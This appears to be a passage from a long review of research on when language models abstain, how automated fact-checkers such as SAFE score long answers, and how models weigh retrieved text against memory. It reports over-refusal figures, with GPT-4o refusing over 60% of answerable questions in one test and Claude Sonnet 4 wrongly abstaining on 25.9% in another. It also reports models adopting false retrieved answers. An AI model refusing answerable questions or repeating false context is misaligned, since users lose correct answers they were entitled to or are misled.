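With semantic entropy, a program outside the model determines when to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their own confidence signal to decide when to abstain, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*). They converted 1,000 of the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test into multiple-choice questions with four options.

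Kumaran and colleagues first made models choose an answer to each question, and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. In GPT-4o, confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the difficulty of the question did.

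Abstaining did not help GPT-4o much. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%, but it abstained on 56.6% of them. Per 100 questions, it gave up 33.7 right answers to avoid 22.9 wrong ones. Under the points scheme, this raises the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 1.5.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, along the difference between its average activity on high-confidence and on low-confidence questions. Gemma had answered all of these questions correctly. On 500 other questions, it abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

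The last two columns below follow from the reported rates.

| Strongest steering towards | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| High confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 49.9 | 43.1 |

Moving from one extreme to the other added about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, the two settings score almost the same, at 6 and 7 points per 100 questions. Steering made Gemma answer more often but did not add to its knowledge.

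The result also doesn't show that Gemma can distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A probe of its activity just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and a model can consistently act on a confidence signal that poorly predicts whether its answers are correct.

It is also somewhat unclear what the steering changed. The researchers ranked questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining, so the resulting direction may partly represent a tendency to choose the abstain option. That would make some of the effect unsurprising. They attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence between the answers and the abstain option, and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

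In a final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below that, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the instruction, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. It followed the thresholds only after the researchers tried 20 rewordings and picked the one that worked best.

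## SAFE: checking a long answer one claim at a time

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, compares each claim in a long answer with Google search results, whereas repeated sampling uses nothing from outside the model. Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), along with LongFact, a collection of questions that call for detailed answers. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 wrote the 2,280 questions, which cover 38 topics.

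SAFE builds on a simpler method that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) presented in *FActScore*. They found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, and a single verdict on such a sentence can't show which parts are supported. So they split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supports. Human annotators did this for biographies of 183 people, which cost $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%.

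Min and colleagues also automated the method, but it relies on a single Wikipedia page, which is a narrow source. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. FActScore rejects the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because that fact appears on the film's page, not Flaherty's.

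### The steps, applied to an invented biography

SAFE has six steps, and a language model carries out all of them except the search itself. The original version used GPT-3.5, according to the benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025).

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Drop claims that are irrelevant to the question.
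4. Write a search query for each remaining claim.
5. Read the short extracts that Google returns, then write another query. By default there are five searches per claim.
6. Label the claim supported or not supported.

Suppose someone asks for a biography of Elna Torvik, an invented engineer, and a model writes: "Elna Torvik was an engineer, born in Bergen in 1921. She designed the Hestvik Bridge, which opened in 1956. In the 1960s she taught evening classes in Bergen, a city with a rainy climate."

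The first step gives seven claims. The second turns "It opened in 1956" into "The Hestvik Bridge opened in 1956", and the third drops the remark about the weather. To check the opening year, the model might search for "Hestvik Bridge opening year" and then for "Hestvik Bridge history". The table shows how the process could end.

| Claim after rewriting | True? | What the searches find | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
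| Elna Torvik was an engineer | Yes | An obituary that says so | Supported |
| Elna Torvik was born in Bergen | Yes | The same obituary | Supported |
| Elna Torvik was born in 1921 | Yes | The same obituary | Supported |
| Elna Torvik designed the Hestvik Bridge | Yes | A page about the bridge | Supported |
| The Hestvik Bridge opened in 1956 | No | A page that gives 1958 | Not supported |
| Elna Torvik taught evening classes in Bergen in the 1960s | Yes | Nothing, because the only record is a printed staff list | Not supported |
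| Bergen has a rainy climate | Yes | No search | Irrelevant |

The last two claims about Torvik and her bridge get the same label, although one is false and the other is true.

### Precision and F1@K

If a checker labels T claims and finds S of them supported, the precision of the answer is

P = S/T.

For the Torvik biography this is 4/6, or 0.67. The true share is 5/6, or 0.83, because the search missed the evening classes.

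Precision alone favors short answers. If the model had written only "Elna Torvik was an engineer", its precision would have been 1. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. Their experiments suggest that the model uses up its more reliable knowledge first and then adds less certain details. FActScore also leaves out any question on which the model abstains, so abstaining doesn't lower the score.

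Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of recall, meaning how much of a complete answer the model provided. K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall:

R_K = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K),

with a score of 0 if no claim is supported. With K set at 8, the Torvik biography has a recall of 0.5 and an F1@8 of 0.57. The one-sentence version has a recall of 0.125 and scores only 0.22.

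The correction can change which model looks best. In the 2024 results that *HalluLens* cites, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. If all of Haiku's answers were alike, those figures would imply about 39 supported claims per answer, well short of 64.

The score still depends on the choice of K. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4% when K was 178. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that changing K could move the score of identical answers by more than 0.1. The paper also tested a model whose training had led it to answer in very few words. On biographies, that model averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer and had the highest precision of six models but the lowest F1@K. Developers who use a checker's score as a training signal need to avoid rewarding models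 for saying so little.

### SAFE against human annotators

The 2024 comparison covered about 16,000 facts that people had already labelled, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact-checking*. SAFE agreed with the human labels 72% of the time. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE was judged correct in 76 of 100 randomly chosen disagreements. SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than the annotators, according to Greyling's post on a software vendor's blog, *Agentic Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) for LLMs*.

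Wei and colleagues called this performance "superhuman". The researcher Gary Marcus objected that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, as BTW Media reported in *Google's DeepMind unveils a superhuman AI system*. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) also point out in *VERISCORE* that the comparison used only the biographies from FActScore. FActScore's annotators had worked from English Wikipedia, whereas SAFE could search the whole web, so both could be right when SAFE found support for a claim and an annotator did not. Some of SAFE's 76 wins may therefore reflect a broader source rather than better judgement.

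In a fairer test by Zhao and colleagues, three annotators with full internet access checked 786 facts from biographies. SAFE matched their majority verdict 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% for FActScore. SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer, about an eighth of what Min and colleagues had paid for human annotation. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, BAFE, starts with a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if that page doesn't support the claim. It matched the majority verdict 89.3% of the time, took 7 minutes and cost $0.07 per answer.

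### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

Newer checkers use stronger models that can open web pages, but their validation often resembles SAFE's. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model with web access looked for errors in answers to typical ChatGPT requests. People who independently checked the same claims agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to find more real errors than the people did.

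In a separate test on LongFact and FActScore prompts, OpenAI's o3 model marked each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI measured an error rate of 1% or lower for gpt-5-thinking with browsing on. A rate that low is sensitive to the checker's own mistakes. If 1% of claims were false, a checker that wrongly rejected 1% of the true ones would roughly double the measured rate.

*CAAFC* (2026) reports much higher agreement with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.946 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the three volunteers judged each claim using evidence they had been given, and the comparison included only labels on which the models were unanimous. It therefore tests whether a checker can read evidence in clear cases, but not whether it can find it.

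The most informative audit is of VeriScore, which Song and colleagues designed as a successor to SAFE. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to make each one clear from the start. Two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two people agreed with each other on 78%. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its acceptances are therefore much more reliable than its rejections, at least as a guide to what the evidence supports.

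*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on harder material, 621 claims from 15 research reports that AI systems had written on specialist questions. Running on GPT-4.1, SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims correctly. The published figures imply that about 61% of the claims were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have scored higher. SAFE recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims, partly because the evidence is often spread across a paper and does not fit in a search extract.

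Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, uses the whole report as context, summarises the documents it finds, and then generates follow-up questions about each one. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the same checker had proposed corrections to the benchmark's labels, which experts then accepted or rejected. On SciFact, an existing collection of scientific claims, its verdicts matched the original labels 84.6% of the time. Checking only whether each citation supports its claim would be simpler but would miss claims without citations.

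### What "not supported" means

A claim without support may be false, or the search may have failed to settle it. Two studies had people judge claims against search results or web pages, and treated these outcomes separately. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Song and colleagues used 320 claims from more varied answers.

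| Study | Supported | Contradicted | Not settled by the evidence | Impossible to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 55% | 2.8% | 42.2% | – |
| Niwa and colleagues | 48.6% | 13.1% | 29.2% | 9.1% |

SAFE puts contradicted and unsettled claims under one label. If a checker did the same in these two studies, only 6% of the claims with that label would be contradicted in the first study and 31% in the second, and the rest would be unsettled. In the study by Niwa and colleagues, all but two claims had at least one candidate page, so the problem was not a lack of pages to read.

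*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopaedia articles written from a model's memory, uses separate labels for claims that are "refuted" and claims with "insufficient" evidence. A claim counts as refuted only if the evidence contradicts it. Without that rule, the share of false claims would look too high. The distinction also affects how a system should revise an answer. In the Torvik biography, it could correct the bridge's opening year to 1958, but it should leave out the evening classes or mark them as unconfirmed, because saying that she never taught would add a new falsehood.

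### Support that adds little evidence

A "supported" label can also mislead. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that said the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala "various debutant director awards", although a table in the same article listed only one. PerplexityAI repeated the error. If other websites copied the sentence, five searches could return five pages that all repeat the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues saw many duplicate results in SAFE's searches. Their checker did better with a single search, although starting from Wikipedia probably also helped.

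A checker can also judge a claim from memory instead of using the evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and a set of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then removed the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this several times. A checker that depends on evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the supporting sentences are gone.

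Models without special training often kept their original verdict. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, Llama 3 8B still gave the verdict "supported" after the supporting sentence was removed, and it cited another sentence that did not justify the verdict. Such a verdict expresses the checker's pattern confidence, even though it comes with a citation. Keeping the verdict is sometimes legitimate, because the remaining sentences may also support the claim, so the test can overstate the problem. Still, the result fits Sun and colleagues' finding that models often keep mistaken beliefs when given accurate evidence.

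A model's memory can also influence the search. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a checker that uses Llama 3.1 to write documents that guide its search. They asked for documents supporting the claim, refuting it or taking a neutral view. About half of the evidence retrieved was unique to each version, but the final verdicts remained fairly stable. Llama sometimes refused to write a supporting document for a claim it judged false, which tilted the search against that claim. Another checker, FIRE, relies on memory by design. *MAD-Fact* describes it as searching only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. This saves money, but a familiar falsehood can pass without a search.

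### True claims in a misleading whole

Checking claims separately ignores how they fit together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A version that puts the outing with John first suggests that it provoked the violence, although every event in that version happened.

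They built 1,303 sets of such stories from summaries of books and television series, and tested whether checkers could tell the accurate versions from the reordered ones. FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. GPT-4o mini, reading each text as a whole, did best, but reached only 0.64. A checker that also compared the order of events improved on the claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between models, notes that a set of facts can also mislead if it has lost its caveats or counterevidence.

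How a program splits the text also affects the score. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a single description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Trivial claims like that one raise precision without adding useful information. Precision also weights every claim equally, so an error in the main answer counts no more than an error in an aside. This matters because all six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate at checking claims that directly answered the question than at checking supplementary ones.

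It is unclear whether a relevance check helps. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's check removed claims worth verifying, and Zhao and colleagues left the step out of BAFE. Amatya and colleagues found that filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that gave long answers, so padding does raise scores. But only 55% of the claims their filter removed were actually irrelevant.

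### The price of better checking

Better sources reduce false support but leave more true claims unconfirmed. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported, and precision fell by about 20 points. Niwa and colleagues used a broader list of 1,397 approved web domains, including government, company and news sites. Human checking against those sources cost about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer of 11 claims.

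Reading documents more thoroughly costs less than that, but is still expensive compared with SAFE. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or about $35 for an answer with 30 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim, but lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

Deng and colleagues trained checkers whose verdicts depended more on the evidence than those of models with standard training. They used pairs of examples, one with the evidence and the correct verdict, and one without the evidence, labelled "not enough information". The method needs examples in which someone has marked the supporting sentences, and any they miss would teach the model to reject good evidence. To reduce this risk, Deng and colleagues used three other models to look for unmarked support.

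Another option is to use several checkers, as *MAD-Fact* does by having models debate each claim. Each added model requires more computation, but the benefit may not grow in proportion. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Human checkers also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. Most of the hidden claims contained deliberate errors. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successively stronger AI checkers.

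The specialists did not simply accept the checkers' verdicts. In 22.4% of the cases in the study's breakdown, they corrected a mistake after seeing a checker's correct verdict, and in 2.8% a wrong verdict misled them. Building the full benchmark of 944 claims took experts more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim.

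## Retrieved text that lacks the answer or contradicts the model's memory

SAFE and its successors check an answer after a model has written it, but a model that uses retrieval has to weigh the retrieved text against its own memory while it answers. This is hard when the text lacks the answer, and harder when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

### Sufficient and insufficient text

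Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, distinguish text that contains an answer from text that is only on the same topic. They call a text sufficient context for a question if its information allows a plausible, definitive answer, and insufficient if the information is missing, incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, whether or not the story is true, while one that only explains what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient.

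A program can judge whether the text is sufficient before the model replies, because sufficiency doesn't depend on the correct answer. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the text and one worked example, and had it break the question into steps before deciding. Its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

People had labelled the text as insufficient for 52 of those questions (45%). The first three columns of figures show how five models responded to them.

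| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong when the text was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |

Joren and colleagues also argue that adding text makes models too willing to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without text and 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. But these figures cover all questions, including those where the text contained the answer. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions, where 77.4% of the texts were sufficient. A model that answered only the questions with sufficient text would have abstained on 22.6%, close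 to Gemini's 18.6%.

Gemma provides better evidence. According to Rashtchian and Juan, it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% wrongly when given insufficient text. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the second covers only the questions for which the text was insufficient, and those may be harder.

Retrieved text seems to raise or lower a model's confidence depending on the kind of text. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 science questions with different kinds of evidence and asked it to state its confidence. Unrelated text lowered its average confidence from 0.85 to 0.71 and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. Relevant text with about half its sentences missing raised confidence to 0.93 and accuracy to 77%. GPT-4o's confidence and accuracy moved in the same directions. So irrelevant text can cause more wrong answers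 without raising stated confidence, at least in these two models.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

A system that abstains whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would lose many correct answers. On the larger question sets, Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Often the model had already learned the answer in training, or the text supplied the one fact it was missing. Some questions also had only two possible answers, which made guessing easier.

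Whether a blanket rule of abstaining improves a model's score depends on the model and the penalty for wrong answers. On the 52 questions in the table, with a penalty of 1, the answers Gemini 1.5 Pro gave lowered its score by about 31 points per 100 questions, while those GPT-4o gave raised its score by about 8. GPT-4o would have scored higher by abstaining on all 52 only if the penalty had been above 1.5.

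Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals. A smaller model labels the text as sufficient or insufficient, and the answering model rates its own answer. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past answers, uses both to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. The system abstains when this estimate exceeds a cutoff, which a developer can make stricter for medical questions than for others.

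This raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain was for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions, when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. On Musique, which requires combining several facts, the fitted formula gave the label a weight of zero for Gemma, so the label added nothing.

Training a model to abstain worked worse. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 questions and replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know" where the retrieved text was insufficient. On Musique, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

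Newer models still handle insufficient information poorly. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed necessary information from clinical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. GPT-5 chose it in only 19.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the older GPT-4o. That test involved no retrieval, but Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, found similar weaknesses when models were given documents. They took questions that leading models had answered correctly and introduced flaws such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false premise. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right kind of flaw. With single documents, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved the results.

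More cautious models can also refuse questions that are answerable. In the single-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 caught every contradiction between sources in its tests, but wrongly abstained on 25.9% of questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

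### ClashEval: false passages against correct memories

When retrieved text lacks the answer, a model may answer from memory instead, but when the text gives a false answer, the model must reject it to avoid the error. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the second case with more than 1,200 questions on drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places.

Each model first answered from memory, then again with a relevant passage that was either intact or had the answer changed. Wu and colleagues multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places to three degrees, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

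The table covers cases in which only the memory or only the passage was right.

| Model | Adopted the false answer when its memory was right | Kept its false answer when the passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All six models used correct passages well. They differed far more in how often false passages misled them, and stronger models were not always more resistant to them. GPT-4o topped a popular chatbot ranking at the time but adopted false answers nearly twice as often as Claude Opus.

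Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its memory by the probability it gave to the words of its unaided answer. For every 10-percentage-point rise in that probability, the chance that the model followed the retrieved passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

Models were also less likely to accept a retrieved value when it was implausible. The correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for one use was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a passage gave that dose, but kept 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg. This tendency protects against absurd errors but not plausible ones, which a human reader would also find hardest to notice.

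In a separate run, adding four similar documents reduced GPT-4o's rate of adopting false answers from 58.2% to 38.3%. But the added documents also made both GPT-4o and Claude Opus slightly to noticeably less accurate when the original passage was correct. Models also relied less on the passage when told to use reasonable judgement than when told to follow it strictly.

### The same conflict in newer models

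Newer models still follow false text by default. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each preceded by one false sentence. In a second condition, the model answered first and was then shown the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The figures show how often each model gave the false answer.

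| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The models couldn't answer many of the questions anyway, so these rates don't show that models have become easier to mislead since ClashEval. But ignorance explains only part of the result. In another version, where the prompt reminded each model of its earlier answer before giving the false sentence, GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Claude did so on 93.2% of its own. The scoring may overstate the problem somewhat, because it searched answers for the false name and could have counted replies that mentioned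 the name only to reject it.

The newer commercial models can answer from memory when their context contains a false sentence, but they usually do so only when instructed to. The same instruction would presumably also make them ignore a correct update.

The link with prior knowledge still holds. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 94.6% of obscure subjects and 71.0% of famous ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least persuaded by text about facts that change over time or are disputed, and that whether a fact is of this kind predicts resistance better than popularity does. This is unfortunate, because changing facts are a good reason to use retrieval. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but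 that sample contained mostly stable facts.

A plausible false text can also mislead a model on questions it is meant to answer from memory. Jeripity Venkata reports in *Task Matters* (2025) that GPT-5.2's accuracy on such questions fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible text contradicted the model's memory.

### Training a model without names

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, July 2026) proposes removing most of the conflict between retrieved text and the model's memory by giving the model little to remember. Before pretraining, a program replaces the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with labels such as "PERSON74", but leaves numbers and dates unchanged. Each label stays the same within a document but not across documents, so the model can follow a story without learning facts about a real person.

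Pretraining then proceeds as usual. When someone asks a question, the program replaces the names in the question and the retrieved text, then restores the original names in the answer.

Cohen and colleagues trained matched pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on ordinary text and the other on text without names. They then trained both further on examples from each test. The results below are for models with 1.7 billion weights, pretrained on 10 billion tokens.

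| Test | Standard model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, from memory | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD, from memory | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| SQuAD, with the passage | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved text | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved text | 52.8 | 63.4 |

The knowledgeless model also abstained more often, on 19% of the Natural Questions compared with 11% for the other model, and its confidence was better calibrated. When both models could decide whether to search, the knowledgeless model searched more often and gave fewer unsupported answers, 13.2% compared with 21.5%.

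The loss is nearly all factual recall, so the model has little to rely on when retrieval fails. The method also depends on the program that finds names. That program missed an estimated 10% to 13% of the names in the training text, and it can give "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different labels. Leaving real names in the input lowered the score on FEVER, a fact-checking test, from 93.8 to 89.6.

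It is also unclear whether forgetting causes the improvement. Cohen and colleagues continued training a standard model on text without names. Its average score with supplied evidence rose from 43.1 to 46.8, most of the way to the 48.1 of a model that had never seen the names, while its recall fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. The extra training may account for some of the gain, but much of the benefit may be available without giving up memory.

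The largest models in the study had 3 billion weights, and none was trained on more than 20 billion tokens, so the results may not carry over to commercial models. Cohen and colleagues inserted irrelevant or misleading sentences into good evidence, which lowered the knowledgeless model's score from 92.0 to 82.6 and the standard model's from 91.2 to 78.5. A more important limitation is that the study, unlike ClashEval, did not test passages whose only answer was false. A model that remembers almost nothing about a person would have little basis for rejecting a false claim about that person.

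### When to trust the text

A model that always follows the retrieved text will repeat any errors in it, but retrieval is useless if the model always answers from memory. Which is worse depends on how often the text is right.

In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues tried a correction that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the retrieved passage. Models are generally more confident with a passage, so the correction ranks each answer's probability against those of other answers produced the same way (with or without a passage) and keeps the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

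But the published rates imply that the passage was right in only about half of these cases. The table shows what accuracy would be if the passage were right more or less often, assuming that answers matching neither the passage nor the model's memory are equally common whichever of the two is right.

| Share of conflicts in which the text is right | Always trust the text | Always trust memory | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with the correction |
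|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 75.9% | about 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 84.5% | about 77% |

With good sources, the correction does harm, and simply believing the text does best. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a general version of this result. If a rule takes no account of the share of reliable texts, f, its average score is

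S(f) = f × S(text right) + (1 − f) × S(text wrong),

which is a straight line. The best possible score for each f is a curve that lies on or above every such line, so a fixed rule falls behind wherever it is not exactly the best choice.

The size of the disagreement between a model's memory and a retrieved text doesn't help decide which to trust. AdaCAD gives the text more influence the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham Van and Tran tested it on Llama 3.1 with text that stated false facts. The extra influence averaged 0.375 when the model's memory was right and 0.367 when it was not. On questions that Llama could answer without the text, AdaCAD gave wrong answers 69.7% of the time. Ordinary prompting gave wrong answers 19.9% of the time and led the model to abstain more often.

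Their own system has the model write down what it knows about the facts in the text, and repeats this to see which statements recur. A trained classifier then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The user supplies an estimate of f, and the system uses it to adjust the odds of answers that come from the text. Suppose such an answer has a probability of 0.40 when a quarter of texts are reliable. If three quarters are reliable, the system multiplies its odds by 9, from 2:3 to 6:1, which raises the probability to 0.86. With a penalty of 1, the system would abstain in the first case and answer in the second.

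Pham Van and Tran tested the system on questions whose supporting facts they had left intact, removed, falsified or mixed with false ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from 2026, it scored 45.3 points (right minus wrong answers per 100 questions), compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. When they varied the share of correct texts and gave the system the true share, it was never significantly worse than the best alternative.

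In practice, someone has to estimate that share, and the probabilities have to be well calibrated. On ClashEval, with Llama, the system assigned an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time. A method that ignored the passages and abstained on 62% of questions scored better there, since 89% of the passages were false. The system also needs the model's memory to be reasonably accurate. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, many of which Qwen couldn't answer correctly from memory, the system scored 2.0, while ordinary prompting with the same text scored 11.4.

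## How tests reward guessing, and the proposal to state the penalty

Most ways of making a model abstain also make it withhold some correct answers, as GPT-4o did in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. Adopting such a method usually lowers the model's accuracy (the share of all questions it answers correctly), which is the main figure on most public tests.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that hallucinations persist in large part because tests reward guessing. The paper, which *Nature* published in April 2026, revises the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It presents a theory of why pretraining produces falsehoods and another of why later training doesn't remove them. It also proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the test question.

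### Writing valid text and recognising it

In their theory of pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. They prove that a model that is bad at judging validity must also be bad at writing valid text.

They start with a finite set of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are errors. The judging test draws half its examples from the training distribution, where every text is valid, and half at random from the errors. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/E, the text counts as judged valid, and otherwise as judged an error. The theorem is then

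writing error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes texts above the 1/E cutoff and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from considering the two possible judging mistakes separately. If the model judges an error to be valid, it must have given that error a probability above 1/E. The same error makes up only 1/(2E) of the judging test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

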